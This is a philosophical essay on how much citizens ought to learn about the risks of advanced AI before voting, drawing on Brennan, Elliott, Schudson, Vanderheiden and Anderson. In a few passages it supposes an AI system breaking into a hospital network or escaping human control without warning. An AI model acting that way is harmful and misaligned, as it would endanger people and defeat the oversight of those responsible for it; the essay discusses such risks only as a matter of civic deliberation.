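Jason Brennan's *Polluting the Polls*, a paper on when citizens should abstain from voting, uses a far smaller chance that one vote will decide an election. He imagines 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of favouring the better candidate, whose victory would add $33 billion to the economy. By a formula he takes from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, a vote for that candidate is worth 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. The formula assumes that voters choose independently and that the probability of each choice is known, so with 122 million voters, a lean of half a percentage point makes the result practically certain. But nobody knows that probability so precisely before an election, which is why favourites sometimes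 lose.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that the chance cannot be so small in an open race, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reports in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord assumes only that the likelihood of the possible results rises to a single peak and falls on both sides. In outline, if there are *n* voters and the underdog has a chance *q* of winning, about *n*/2 of the possible results are wins for the underdog. These share a total probability of *q*, so they average 2*q*/*n* each. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is nearer to it than any of the underdog's wins, so a tie is at least as likely as their average. In 2008 Al Franken won a Senate seat in Minnesota by 312 votes out of some 2.8 million. If the underdog in a race of that size has a 25% chance, a single vote has at least a 1 in 5.6 million chance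 of deciding it. The proof doesn't cover US presidential elections, which are decided state by state.

Suppose an American is deciding whether to spend ten hours studying the risks of advanced AI before a presidential election. Every input in the table is an assumption, including the first, which applies the 2008 average to a later election.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance of casting the deciding vote | 1 in 60 million |
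| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if the better candidate wins | 0.01 percentage points |
| Lives that the catastrophe would take | 330 million, roughly the population of the United States |
| Value of saving one life | $13 million |
| Chance that study improves her vote | 5% |

Together, the first two inputs give her vote a 1 in 600 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 330 million lives gives an expected 0.00055 lives saved, worth $7,150. Five percent of that is about $360, or $36 an hour for ten hours of study.

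Almost none of this value goes to her. If she counts only her own life, ten hours of study are worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so Downs is right about a selfish voter. If she cares about other Americans as much as herself, each hour of study does as much good as donating $36, which is more than many people earn in an hour. The size of the country matters less than it might seem because, as Ord points out, a vote in a larger electorate is less likely to be decisive but affects more people if it is.

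The result is extremely sensitive to guesses. If the better candidate would cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, her study is worth less than $4 an hour. If she lives in one of the closest states of 2008, the original $360 an hour rises to about $2,100. *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* cites Brennan and Christopher Freiman, who think that preparing to vote well takes at least 100 hours. That much study would also bring the original figure below $4 an hour. Nobody has a good way to measure how much a president would change the risk of an AI catastrophe.

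The 5% is just as uncertain. It has to be a net figure, because studying may also turn a good vote into a bad one. The philosopher Michael Hannon (2022) argues that it is not obvious that more knowledgeable voters make better decisions, and warns that attempts to cure ignorance may increase polarization. If the good and bad effects cancel out, studying is worth nothing, however many lives are at stake.

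So the calculation can't prove that she ought to study. Even if the figures were reliable, many activities that do others $36 worth of good an hour, such as an extra shift at a food bank, aren't duties. But the calculation does refute the claim that one citizen's influence is too small to matter to anyone. A sceptic may reply that a chance of 1 in 60 million is effectively zero. Gelman answers this kind of remark by arguing that a decision-maker has to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, because she will multiply the chance by a very large number.

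Cameron Boult, in *The Epistemic Responsibilities of Citizens in a Democracy*, describes two other replies to Downs. Gerry Mackie argues that people vote not only to make someone win but also to strengthen the mandate behind a candidate or cause, which a vote can do even if it doesn't decide the outcome. This fits the 2026 midterms, after which politicians argued about what the size of the vote against data centers meant. One vote adds very little to a mandate, but it always adds something. Thomas Christiano replies that citizens can share the work of learning. If John knows about climate change and his friend Linda knows about foreign policy, each can rely on the other, provided they know enough about each other to do so sensibly. A citizen with a well-informed friend might need to spend one hour learning about an issue instead of ten.

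### Staying at home

Brennan accepts that a single bad vote does almost no harm. By his figures, a voter in North Dakota endangers her neighbours more by driving five minutes to the polling station than by voting foolishly. He still thinks she ought not to vote foolishly, because people should not take part in collectively harmful activities if they can stay out of them with little personal sacrifice. A Tongan fisherman who has to feed his children may join his neighbours in fishing with bleach, although it ruins the reef, because he would otherwise go hungry. A bad voter doesn't have this excuse because she can stay at home.

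If Brennan is right about this, having little influence is no general excuse, and it can't cancel the duty to understand. He objects to that duty because learning enough economics and social science to vote well takes years that a person could spend on medicine or the violin, and she can contribute to society by going to work. He thinks voting is like surgery in that nobody has to do it, but anyone who does should do it well. On his view, an ignorant citizen therefore does her part by abstaining.

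Abstaining on AI is often less simple than it sounds. A voter who knows about schools but not about AI could skip a referendum question on superintelligence and answer the rest, but in a race for Congress she can't limit her vote to schools. She must also realise that she is ignorant, and people who have never looked at a subject tend to misjudge how much they don't know. *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* adds that a citizen who stays at home acts responsibly only if she does so because she recognises her obligation and thinks this is the best way to meet it. For that she needs some idea of what an informed vote on AI would involve, so even a conscientious abstainer has some learning to do.

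Opponents of abstention think more is at stake than avoiding bad votes. Maskivker, in *Why there is a moral duty to vote*, treats voting as a means to justice, and the previous section gave a reason to agree, at least in close elections. Even Brennan allows that people might have a duty to vote rationally if a well-functioning democracy could not otherwise survive, though he thinks democracies now survive without this. But catastrophic risk includes the lasting loss of self-government, so someone who takes that danger from AI seriously could accept Brennan's argument and still conclude that his exception applies.

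### Does voting make people worse thinkers?

Another argument against sending uninformed people to the polls is that voting carelessly can damage their character. *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* argues that people become intellectually responsible by practice, as they become honest, and that some surroundings make this hard. For example, if an online course never checks for work written by AI, students who only want the credit learn to cheat. A village of 250 people that votes on how to share its water is a better place to practise than a nation of millions. Daily life teaches the villagers most of what they need to know, whereas voting well in a large nation takes a lot of work and voting carelessly brings the voter no penalty. People who vote carelessly at every election therefore get used to neglecting an intellectual duty, and campaigns that urge everyone to vote, whatever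 they know, make this worse.

Siscoe (2024), in *Can Voting Make You a Bad Person?*, makes the same case for general readers. He cites a survey in which a third of American voters could not identify their senator and representative, and another in which only 28% of people knew their state representative. He admits he had to look up his own while writing the article.

These surveys show that voters are ignorant, but not that voting made them so. To show that, someone would have to compare voters with similar people who never vote, and find that the voters had grown more careless in other parts of life too. The questions are also a doubtful test. Boult reports Arthur Lupia's criticism that nobody has shown such quizzes measure political knowledge in general, and notes that results change significantly when people get a dollar for each correct answer or a day to respond. A citizen might forget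 her senator's name and still understand why a skilled AI system is hard to contain.

People who deny the duty can't use this argument, because it depends on voters having intellectual obligations to neglect. Siscoe accepts that if they have none, voting can't make them irresponsible in this way. Instead of telling careless voters to stay at home, he recommends patience, more information, and practice in open-mindedness, humility and curiosity, for instance by listening to someone they disagree with.

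### Fair votes without informed voters

A *pure proceduralist* values democracy because its procedures are fair or treat people as equals, whatever the quality of the results. The philosopher David Estlund points out that a procedure can be fair to people who are neither clever nor well informed. If fairness is all that matters, a voter who knows nothing about AI has not failed anyone.

Boult classifies this view and other theories of democracy by their answers to two questions. The first is whether taking part in democracy gives citizens a responsibility to be informed or to think well, and the second is whether citizens generally know enough and think well enough. Pure proceduralists answer no to the first question, which makes them *non-epistemicists* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). *Pessimists*, such as Brennan, and *optimists* both think citizens have this responsibility,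 but pessimists think citizens fail to meet it, while optimists think they tend to meet it. So Brennan and other critics of ignorant voters can accept that voters have intellectual duties while complaining that voters neglect them.

In *Why no vote is deplorable*, Hannon (2020) comes close to non-epistemicism. He argues that people get a say because they have to live with the result, and that complaints about their ignorance inevitably lead to attacks on their right to vote. But having a right does not settle how a person ought to use it. Brennan observes that he has the right to attend a neo-Nazi rally, but that it would still be wrong for him to go. Hannon also concedes that the harm voters do collectively may be enough to create a duty to vote well.

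Miguel Egler, in *Striking a Balance* on the Blog of the APA, objects that fairness can't be enough in a decision procedure, because coin tosses and lotteries would be fair too. If Congress tossed a coin over the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, no citizen would have more influence than any other, but hardly anyone on either side would consider that a sensible way to decide, because people also want a procedure that tends to get things right.

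AI makes this a bigger problem, because a vote is fair only to those who take part in it. The family in Nairobi and the people born in 2080 have no part in an American election, so its fairness would not justify a catastrophe to them. They would have to live with the result, which is Hannon's reason for giving people a say. Since they have no say, they depend on American voters to decide well.

Egler raises a different worry, that voters who follow the evidence honestly may have to suspend judgment on political questions and then stay out of politics. A citizen might well suspend judgment after reading experts who disagree about AI. But she can be unsure whether a catastrophe will happen and still have a firm view about precautions, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing the house will burn down.

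### How large electorates can know more than their members

Some optimists use the *Condorcet jury theorem* to argue that each voter needs to do only slightly better than chance. The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter has a 51% chance, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time.

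If each of the 10,001 voters instead has a 49% chance of being right, the same mathematics implies that the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Nothing guarantees that voters are above 50% on AI. Boult notes that slanted news, personalised feeds and politicians with agendas can mislead even capable citizens. A question about an unfamiliar technology may also have a wrong answer that appeals to almost everyone, in which case adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

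The theorem also requires people to judge independently. If ten thousand people copy their opinion of AI from one podcaster, their majority is only as reliable as the podcaster. To satisfy both conditions, citizens need to know enough to avoid the most common mistakes and to judge partly for themselves.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist whom Boult counts among the optimists, relies more on the variety of ways people think than on each person's ability. Boult sums up the lesson for individuals as "be yourself!" That duty is easy to meet, and the idea has some merit. A nurse knows how a ward copes when its computers fail, which few AI researchers do. But she can't apply this knowledge to AI unless she has heard that an AI system might break into a hospital's network.

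### Leaving it to guardians

If ordinary voters' judgments are at best slightly better than chance, one response is to leave the decision to people who know much more, as passengers leave landing a plane to the pilot. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for this sort of reason, and Robert Dahl called such rule *guardianship*. The case for it is unusually strong with AI because the subject is technical, few people have mastered it, and some mistakes might be irreversible.

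In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl objects that knowing a technology doesn't make people experts in morals or politics, and that they may not be disinterested. The same objection applies to AI. Tristan Harris attributes a bet to the heads of AI companies, with an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies. An engineer may be the best person to ask whether 20% is the right figure. But her training doesn't cover whether humanity should take the bet, and if she owns shares in her employer, she has a large personal interest in the answer.

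Experts also disagree so deeply about AI that the choice of guardians could decide the outcome in advance. A council of people who think the danger imaginary would let the companies continue, while one whose members agree with Geoffrey Hinton might stop them. Someone outside the council would have to pick its members. Even Brennan, who later defended epistocracy, rejected it in *Polluting the Polls*. There he quoted "You might be correct, but who made you boss?", Estlund's challenge to anyone who claims power because they know more.

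Dahl's objection weakens the experts' claim to rule, but it doesn't show that citizens would choose better. A public that knows nothing about AI understands the risks less well than the engineer does and may not have thought about whether to take them at all. Citizens can still claim the decision because their own lives are at stake, but they would also be deciding for people who have no vote, and they owe it to those people to have some idea of what is being risked.

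Christiano suggests a compromise in which citizens choose the goals and expert officials decide how to reach them. Brennan compares this to a ship whose passengers choose the destination while the crew steers. He objects that existing democracies don't work this way, because voters choose policies as well as goals. Even if they did, citizens who cared only about the goal could make a terrible choice. If they ask for a cure for cancer within ten years, and the only way to get one that fast carries a serious risk of disaster, officials have to tell them so, and citizens have to understand the risk before they choose.

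## How much understanding can reasonably be asked?

A duty to understand the risks of advanced AI could require anything from an evening's reading to a doctorate, and the arguments for the duty mostly leave the amount open. Philosophers who try to set an amount weigh the harm a person's ignorance might do against the effort needed to overcome it.

### Effort in proportion to the stakes

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose rule Vanderheiden adopts, starts from *vincible* ignorance, which a person could overcome with reasonable effort. If something significant is at stake for her or for others, we expect her to make a proportionate effort to overcome it, and we fault her if she doesn't. A man needn't read much about paint before repainting his shed, but he ought to find out whether the old paint in a nursery contains lead before he sands it.

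Applied to AI, the rule seems to set no limit on how much a person must learn. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in a million can multiply it by eight billion lives and get 8,000 expected deaths, which would surely justify spending a few weekends studying the risk. She could make the same calculation for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and if she studied every such danger as much as the rule requires, she would have no time left to earn a living.

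But Rescher ties the effort to the harm a person might cause by acting in ignorance, which can be much smaller than the danger itself. If an asteroid were certain to hit the earth next year and nobody could deflect it, a bus driver wouldn't need to study astronomy, however many people it would kill. A voter affects the outcome through one vote, and on the guesses in the previous section, the expected effect of that vote made an hour of her study worth about $36 to other people. A researcher who decides whether a new model is safe enough to connect to the internet might cause far more harm, so the same danger requires much more study from her.

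The dispute over probability is harder to deal with. A citizen can't tell how much effort is proportionate until she has some idea how likely a catastrophe is, and getting that idea itself takes some effort. If she is sure the danger is imaginary, she will conclude that she needn't study it, though she may be sure only because she has never looked. The political scientist Kevin Elliott describes a similar circle in *Designing a ‘Democracy for Busy People’*, where Powell interviews him about what voters need to know. Some philosophers say that people might do more good if they ignored politics and spent the time helping others directly. Elliott replies that nobody can know this without paying some attention to politics.

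One answer is for citizens to learn in stages. A woman who finds a lump sees a doctor rather than ignoring it or studying oncology, and what the doctor tells her determines how much more she has to do. A first look at the dangers of AI takes a few hours, and anyone who thinks they might be real has reason to take that look. After that, reasonable people will differ in how much more they learn.

### What the parties offer

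In *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, Malcolm measures the stakes by what the vote could change. The more the result could affect people's life, liberty, property and wellbeing, the more competent voters have to be. He compares an easy election to flat-packed furniture, which needs only basic reading skills and a screwdriver, and a hard one to building the furniture from scratch. Elections are easy when the parties and the institutions around them are *politically sound*, which requires four things:

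1. *Justified policies.* All the parties have carefully justified policies that aim, directly or indirectly, to improve the lives of the people they would govern.
2. *Just institutions.* Political institutions are transparent and internally democratic, they divide power between them, and they have to justify major decisions publicly.
3. *Political competence.* The politicians in each party are morally and intellectually able to carry out its policies.
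4. *Accountability.* Political decisions are public, and a press that is free of any political institution can scrutinise and criticise them.

When two sound parties compete, the result affects tax rates but nobody's basic prospects, so voters can get by with little knowledge. Malcolm then adds two smaller parties, one of them unsound. Voters must now be able to see what is wrong with the unsound party, but he considers this a modest requirement, because the two large parties usually get 85% of the vote between them and the unsound one is unlikely to win. If the large parties take a radical turn under untried leaders, voters must study them much more closely. Malcolm thinks British elections from 1997 to 2015 probably met all four conditions. He suggests Jair Bolsonaro's election in Brazil as a possible case of voters falling below the threshold.

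American politics in 2026 does not meet these conditions well for AI. A candidate with no view on superintelligence has no policy on it to justify. Companies make some of the most important decisions, such as whether to train a more capable system. They needn't be internally democratic, and their promises in the White House accord are voluntary. Reporters can't easily scrutinise safety tests that a company keeps to itself. By Malcolm's rule, then, Americans who vote on AI have to work out the issues from scratch.

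Malcolm's rule combines two measures that can conflict. The required competence is supposed to rise with the difference that the vote makes, and also as political soundness falls. Suppose that both candidates for a Senate seat would recklessly let the AI companies carry on as they like. Since the candidates are unsound, voters ought to know a lot. But the companies will carry on whoever wins, so by the other measure voters needn't know anything about AI. The conflict doesn't show in Malcolm's examples because his two sound parties would also produce similar results. If only the difference between candidates counted, voters could ignore any danger that both parties ignored.

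Powell asks Elliott whether voters must demand better parties if both are bad, and how they would know the choices are bad without understanding the subject. Elliott thinks voters should demand better choices, but that only some citizens need to work out what those would be. Everyone else should keep watching, because candidates who are equally bad at this year's election may not be at the next.

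Malcolm requires less understanding of less probable outcomes, so his unsound party matters less because it will probably lose. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely could likewise claim that she needs to understand less about it. But voters know roughly how likely the party is to win from its past share of the vote. There is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, so her claim is only as strong as her reasons for thinking one unlikely.

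A very high threshold would also undermine governments' legitimacy under Malcolm's theory, in which an election that voters decide incompetently is not legitimate. If competence on AI took a hundred hours of study, hardly any electorate would have it, so hardly any government would have legitimate authority, including the authority to restrain AI companies. Malcolm thinks it unfair to make even a highly competent electorate responsible for avoiding governments that would do great harm. He would rather require the parties to offer only good options.

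### Citizens on stand-by

Elliott's book *Democracy for Busy People* (2023) was inspired by his mother's life. She raised him alone while working, without a college degree, and he told Enking in a PBS interview that she voted perhaps once a decade. He thinks she was able to take part in politics, as she later did, but had no time. In his view, any standard of citizenship she could not have met would shut out millions of people like her and leave politics to those with free time.

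His own minimum is the *stand-by citizen*. Liberal Currents' *Taking Inclusion Seriously* quotes the three requirements from the book:

- "Critical attention" consists of a habit of paying attention to politics and the active use of one's own judgment about what one sees.
- "The civic skills needed for participation" include knowing how and when to register and vote, who the candidates and parties are, what they stand for, and what one can expect of the political system.
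- "Upward flexibility" is an openness to doing more than this when something seems to call for it, with no upper limit.

A stand-by citizen may sit out one or more elections, as long as she has paid enough attention to decide that she should. But Elliott does not accept complete inattention. According to Econlib's *A Book Review of Democracy for Busy People, by Kevin J. Elliott*, he thinks people who don't know what is going on or how to take part endanger others as well as themselves, because they are more easily taken in by leaders who promise what democratic institutions can't deliver.

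None of this requires technical knowledge, such as how a company trains a model. A stand-by citizen would notice that AI has become a political issue, find out which candidates want to restrict it, and be ready to vote, write to her representative or march if things got worse. Elliott contrasts her with the citizens of ancient Athens, who needed to know about stone because they might have had to debate which kind to use for the city wall. Voters today choose from a short list of candidates. People who can influence policy in other ways, such as the staff of a federal agency or a member of Congress, need more sophisticated opinions. Econlib's *Inclusion and openness* explains that this division of labour relieves ordinary people of much of the work of government, because some citizens stand for office and others study the subjects they care about most.

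The media scholar Michael Schudson proposed something similar in *The Good Citizen* (1998). His *monitorial citizen* scans the news for signs of danger and may act when she sees one. According to a 1998 Newswise press release for the book, he wanted people to monitor political danger rather than be walking encyclopedias. A review in BookPage reports that he compared such citizens to parents watching their children at a swimming pool, who seem idle but are ready to jump in.

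Schudson also showed that the more demanding ideal is fairly recent, and the political scientist Zaller draws on his history in *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003). In the 1790s, American voters had to know only the character of local candidates. For much of the nineteenth century, a good citizen was a loyal party man who marched in torchlight parades. The ideal of the independent voter who studies the issues came only with reformers in the decades around 1900. According to the historian Michael McGerr, whom Zaller cites, those reformers were well-educated people who couldn't compete in rough party politics and stood to gain from a politics of information and expertise. This doesn't prove their ideal wrong, but it is a reason for caution when people who know a lot about AI say how much everyone else should know.

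### Waiting for the alarm

Citizens who only watch for danger need somebody to warn them. Zaller thinks most news should work like a burglar alarm, which draws attention to an acute problem, and less like a police patrol, which covers a large area where nothing is happening. He rejects what he calls the Full News standard, under which the news should equip citizens to form opinions on all the major issues of the day. He argues that this standard demands more of people than they are able or willing to give.

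Zaller is judging newspapers and television, so it makes sense for him to consider what people are willing to read. Willingness can't limit a moral duty in the same way, because a man who is unwilling to repay a loan still owes the money. What people are able to do still matters, and Elliott's mother would have a good excuse for skipping a long article on AI.

Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, makes two objections to Zaller. The first is that the news already sounds alarms constantly, and many of them are false. In the early 1990s, American television news was full of savage crimes while the murder rate was falling and the rates of other serious crimes were flat. Politicians responded with harsh sentencing laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, often for fairly minor offences. The second objection is that some problems set off no alarm. Journalists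 tend to cover an issue when powerful officials fight about it, and they neglect problems that are too complicated to report easily or too expensive to investigate.

Both errors can happen with AI. A chatbot's sinister remark makes a good headline even if it is no evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. Meanwhile, a company might quietly weaken its safety tests, and no official would have a reason to complain if both parties had decided to leave the company alone. The alarm might also come too late. A burglar alarm is useful because the police can still catch the burglar, but an AI system capable enough to escape human control for good might give no warning that anyone could act on.

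A genuine warning helps only those who recognise it. Parents often expect a drowning child to shout and wave, but many drown quietly, and a parent who doesn't know this can watch it happen without realising that anything is wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real warning about AI, but someone who had never thought about the subject could have taken it for an ordinary hacking story or for the beginning of the end of the world. Elliott and Schudson are probably right about how much time most people can spare, but a stand-by citizen has to learn something about AI before the emergency.

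### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

People who fall short of a reasonable standard are not always to blame for it. *Excusable ignorance* is ignorance for which a person cannot fairly be blamed, and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman thinks there is a great deal of it. His argument, as Vanderheiden reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. A person who does harm out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
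2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if she foresaw that her ignorance might lead to harm and let it continue anyway.
3. People who are ignorant of a danger usually don't know that there is anything they ought to find out.
4. So people are rarely to blame for harm that they do out of ignorance.

A man might pour poison down the sink without knowing that it will reach a lake. If he has never wondered where the water goes, he has had no reason to look it up. Similarly, a voter who has never heard that AI might be dangerous has no reason to ask her candidates about it.

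Vanderheiden replies that this excuses far too much. It would reward people for staying ignorant and apply the duty to know only to those who already knew. He therefore expects people to make a reasonable effort to find out about harms they may be causing, even if they have no particular reason to think they are causing any. He excuses their ignorance only if they remain ignorant after making that effort.

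Vanderheiden's reply is persuasive about what a society should want, but it doesn't quite refute Zimmerman. An excuse can have bad effects and still be valid. A woman who avoids reading about AI so that nobody can blame her must already suspect that there is something to learn, so Zimmerman can blame her too. Their real disagreement is about someone who suspects nothing. Vanderheiden would have such a person search without knowing what to look for, and even a conscientious search might easily miss the risks of AI among thousands of other possible dangers.

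This disagreement matters less for AI as more people hear about its risks. Once a person has heard that a Nobel laureate and more than a thousand employees of AI companies are worried, she knows there is something she doesn't understand. If she then makes no effort to learn more for years, both philosophers can find her at fault, unless illness, poverty or a dying parent left her no time.

She may say that nobody she knows has looked into it either. The philosopher Gideon Rosen defends this kind of excuse with the example of an ordinary American father in 1952 who treats his daughters worse than his sons. The father has heard the arguments for equality, but his view still seems to him plain common sense. Rosen thinks the father acts wrongly but that it would be unfair to blame him. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, whom Vanderheiden also discusses, is wary of such excuses, because if everyone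 excuses a harmful practice for being common, nobody learns that it is wrong. Calhoun is also suspicious of people who gain from their ignorance, such as executives who avoid thinking about ethics because it might cost them money. By that test, we should be slower to excuse an investor in an AI company than the voter whose friends haven't looked into AI's risks either.

### The missing 1990

Climate ethicists usually name a date when ignorance stopped being an excuse. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, published its first report. Governments had requested it two years earlier, and it identified the human causes of harmful climate change based on a scientific consensus. Vanderheiden holds that no state could plead ignorance after that, though one might argue for an earlier date. He does not apply the date to individuals,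 and he read none of the panel's reports until years later.

AI has no exact equivalent. The closest is probably the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025 with the backing of some thirty governments. It covered loss of control but could report only that expert opinion on its likelihood varied greatly. Governments reading it learn that there is a serious dispute, whereas in 1990 they learned what was causing the problem.

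That is still enough to remove one excuse. If one surveyor tells a landlord that his roof may collapse and another says it is sound, the landlord doesn't know whether his tenants are in danger, but he knows he needs to find out. If he does nothing and the roof falls in, he can't plead that the surveyors disagreed. The governments behind the report have been in the same position since early 2025 at the latest. They may reasonably disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they can't excuse a failure to investigate by saying nobody warned them.

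AI companies have even less of an excuse for ignorance, because they own the systems and many of their own employees think those systems may do serious harm. It would be unreasonable to hold a bus driver responsible for his ignorance from the same date. His ignorance stops being a full excuse when he hears of the dispute over AI's risks in a form he can understand and has time to look into it, and that date will vary from person to person.

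### People who never learned how

Some citizens have heard the warnings and have an hour to spare, but lack the skills to use it well. A man who left school at fifteen may never have learned how to compare two sources or tell a forecast from a finding. Pedrini (2025), in *Caring About Our Own Epistemic Capacities qua Responsible Citizens*, asks whether such a lack of education excuses people. She treats citizenship as an institutional role, and on her account people in such roles have a duty to look after the capacities those roles require. A nurse whose eyesight is failing, for example, can't use it as an excuse for continuing to misread labels, because she should get glasses or tell the ward.

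By the same reasoning, the man who left school early may not be to blame for misunderstanding an article about AI, but he would be to blame if he knew that he judged evidence badly and didn't care. Unlike the nurse, who applied for her post and can resign from it, most people are citizens by birth, so heavy demands on them are harder to justify. Pedrini also puts part of the burden on institutions, which should give citizens chances to learn, state the standards of the citizen's role more clearly and help people care about that role. If the man's country has done none of this, he has a strong complaint against it, but he can still ask his daughter to explain the article.

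### A ladder of four levels

What a citizen needs to understand depends on the harm her ignorance could cause, how much time she has and what she already knows. The table uses these factors to set out four levels of understanding. The hours are rough estimates for an adult who reads comfortably and has no prior knowledge of the subject.

| Level | What the person can do | Estimated cost | Who could be held to it |
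|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | Knows that some experts fear a catastrophe from advanced AI and that others don't | Less than 1 hour | Nearly every adult who has access to news |
| Oriented | Has a rough idea of how the harm could happen and who could prevent it, and can usually recognise a serious warning | 5 to 15 hours, then about 6 hours a year | Voters, most teachers, general reporters |
| Able to follow the main arguments | Can put the best case for each side and say where they part | 50 to 150 hours | Legislators, journalists who cover AI, teachers who teach it |
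| Technically competent | Can judge experiments and systems directly | 3,000 hours or more | Developers, some government advisers |

A *voter* needs to be oriented, since someone who is merely aware can't tell a false alarm from a real one. That takes ten hours, or less than twelve minutes a week over a year. Even that would have been hard for Elliott's mother in her worst years, and nobody should have blamed her for falling short. The third level would take a voter nearly two hours a week for a year, and AI is only one of many issues she votes on. She might need to go somewhat further before a referendum on superintelligence, since that vote would be on this issue alone.

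A *teacher* affects more people. If she has a hundred new pupils every year, she will teach three thousand in thirty years, and some of them will repeat her mistakes. A chemistry teacher who never mentions AI needs to understand no more about it than any other voter. But a teacher who runs a lesson on whether AI could end the world should be able to explain both sides well enough that her pupils couldn't easily guess which one she favours.

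How much a *journalist* needs to understand depends on the assignment. A local reporter who covers a vote on a data center can manage with orientation, as long as she doesn't present the result as a verdict on superintelligence. A reporter who covers AI full time decides which warnings reach hundreds of thousands of readers, and she can't tell the false ones from the real ones unless she follows the arguments.

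A legislator has much less excuse than a voter for not understanding the risks of advanced AI. She is one of 535 members of Congress, whereas a voter in a presidential election is one of about 150 million. Learning about what she votes on is part of her job, and a hundred hours is two and a half working weeks. Three thousand hours would be too much to expect, since she also has to deal with hospitals, wars and taxes, but she can employ advisers who have studied the subject for that long.

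A *developer* should already have the technical competence, at least in her own speciality, but she may still lack the level below it. An engineer who makes training cheaper can be superb at her work without having considered how people might lose control of the system she is helping to build. She ought to know the arguments about risk as well as the engineering, because her ignorance could do more harm than almost anyone else's and her salary gives her a motive to stay ignorant.

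A voter who stops at the second level can't check the arguments for herself. She has to take somebody's word for most of what she believes about AI, and so does a legislator once the discussion becomes technical.

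## Can citizens rely on experts who disagree?

People who know no medicine still get good treatment because they know whom to ask. If the same were true of AI, a voter wouldn't need to understand how people could lose control of it. She could find out who the experts are and believe them. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how she might do this.

### Judging whom to believe

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson sets out the best-known method in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Responsible policy on a technical subject has to rest on science that most citizens can't judge, and she asks whether such policy can still be democratic. She thinks it can if citizens are able to make a reliable *second-order assessment*, which means judging whether an expert deserves trust instead of judging the expert's evidence directly. Her method has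 four steps:

1. *Expertise.* The citizen checks whether the speaker is in a position to know. Anderson ranks people from laypeople at the bottom, through holders of science degrees and scientists from other fields, to those who have a doctorate in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose findings other experts build on, and finally its leaders, who may have won major prizes. Outsiders count for more if they have a relevant skill, as when a statistician judges the statistics.
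2. *Honesty.* The citizen looks for conflicts of interest, such as money from somebody who wants people to believe the claim. She also looks for a record of plagiarism, faked data or misrepresenting opponents.
3. *Responsibility.* A responsible expert answers objections, shares data, lets other experts review her work before publication, and doesn't take her findings to the press first. She loses credit if she promotes theories that the public knows to be baseless, such as that HIV does not cause AIDS.
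4. *Consensus.* The citizen finds out whether the trustworthy experts agree, using surveys of their opinions, reviews of the published research and reports by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Once they agree, she should accept their conclusion even if a handful dissent. Until then, she does best to suspend judgment.

Checking whether an expert answers objections often requires no knowledge of the subject. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he hasn't answered. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, a layperson couldn't tell whether this was true, but she could see that it was an answer.

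Anderson applies her method to the claim that people are warming the climate. She concludes that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can easily use the method. Climate scientists' publications, surveys of their opinions and the statements of scientific academies all support the claim. Many Americans nevertheless disagreed with the scientists. She attributes this to misleading news, the separation of people into like-minded groups, and their habit of judging facts by group loyalty.

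### Is the method so easy to use?

The philosopher George Barimah thinks Anderson is much too optimistic. High school doesn't usually teach people to recognise fabricated data, find the main journals in a field, or decide how many scientists must agree before there is a consensus. His main example is a dispute in Ghana in 2015 over two planned trials of Ebola vaccines. The country's Food and Drugs Authority approved them. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one of them was unsafe and worried about including children. Both bodies spoke as institutions, so people couldn't look up the scientist behind a claim and place her on Anderson's ranking. Meanwhile, a rumour spread that the real purpose of the trials was to infect Ghanaians. Parliament suspended the trials. It relented five months later, but they never took place.

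The authority, unlike the academy, was officially responsible for overseeing clinical trials, which was some reason to trust it more. But, as Barimah points out, having a job is not the same as doing it well. He wants scientists themselves to tell people what their qualifications are and whether their colleagues agree. Anderson's method was still of some use in his example, since neither group of experts supported the rumour, but it gave Ghanaians little help in choosing between two qualified groups. Citizens face the same difficulty with AI.

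Robin McKenna, who wrote with Joshi on the duty to listen, raises a different problem. Good policy should follow the best science, but a democratic government also needs the public to accept its policy. Anderson hopes to meet both demands by getting people to recognise trustworthy experts. McKenna replies that this is harder than she supposes, because some ways of winning acceptance are undemocratic. If a government hired an advertising agency to terrify people into supporting controls on AI, it might win their support without making its policy more legitimate. McKenna worries less about milder marketing of science, which he thinks need not stop people from learning to think for themselves and might even help. But AI experts disagree, so anyone running such a campaign would first have to choose which of them to promote.

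### When the experts don't know

The political theorist Melissa Lane, in *When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2013), argues that Anderson and her sceptical opponents all wrongly assume that laypeople can judge only the experts and never their claims. Lane thinks citizens have to examine the claims too, and in her lecture *Experts in Politics* (2024) she takes Socrates as her model. Socrates denied having any expertise, but he questioned two Athenian generals about courage and found their knowledge inadequate. He tested whether people could defend their claims without contradicting themselves, which a patient listener can do without military expertise. Lane also uses Aristotle's remark that a guest is a better judge of a feast than the cook.

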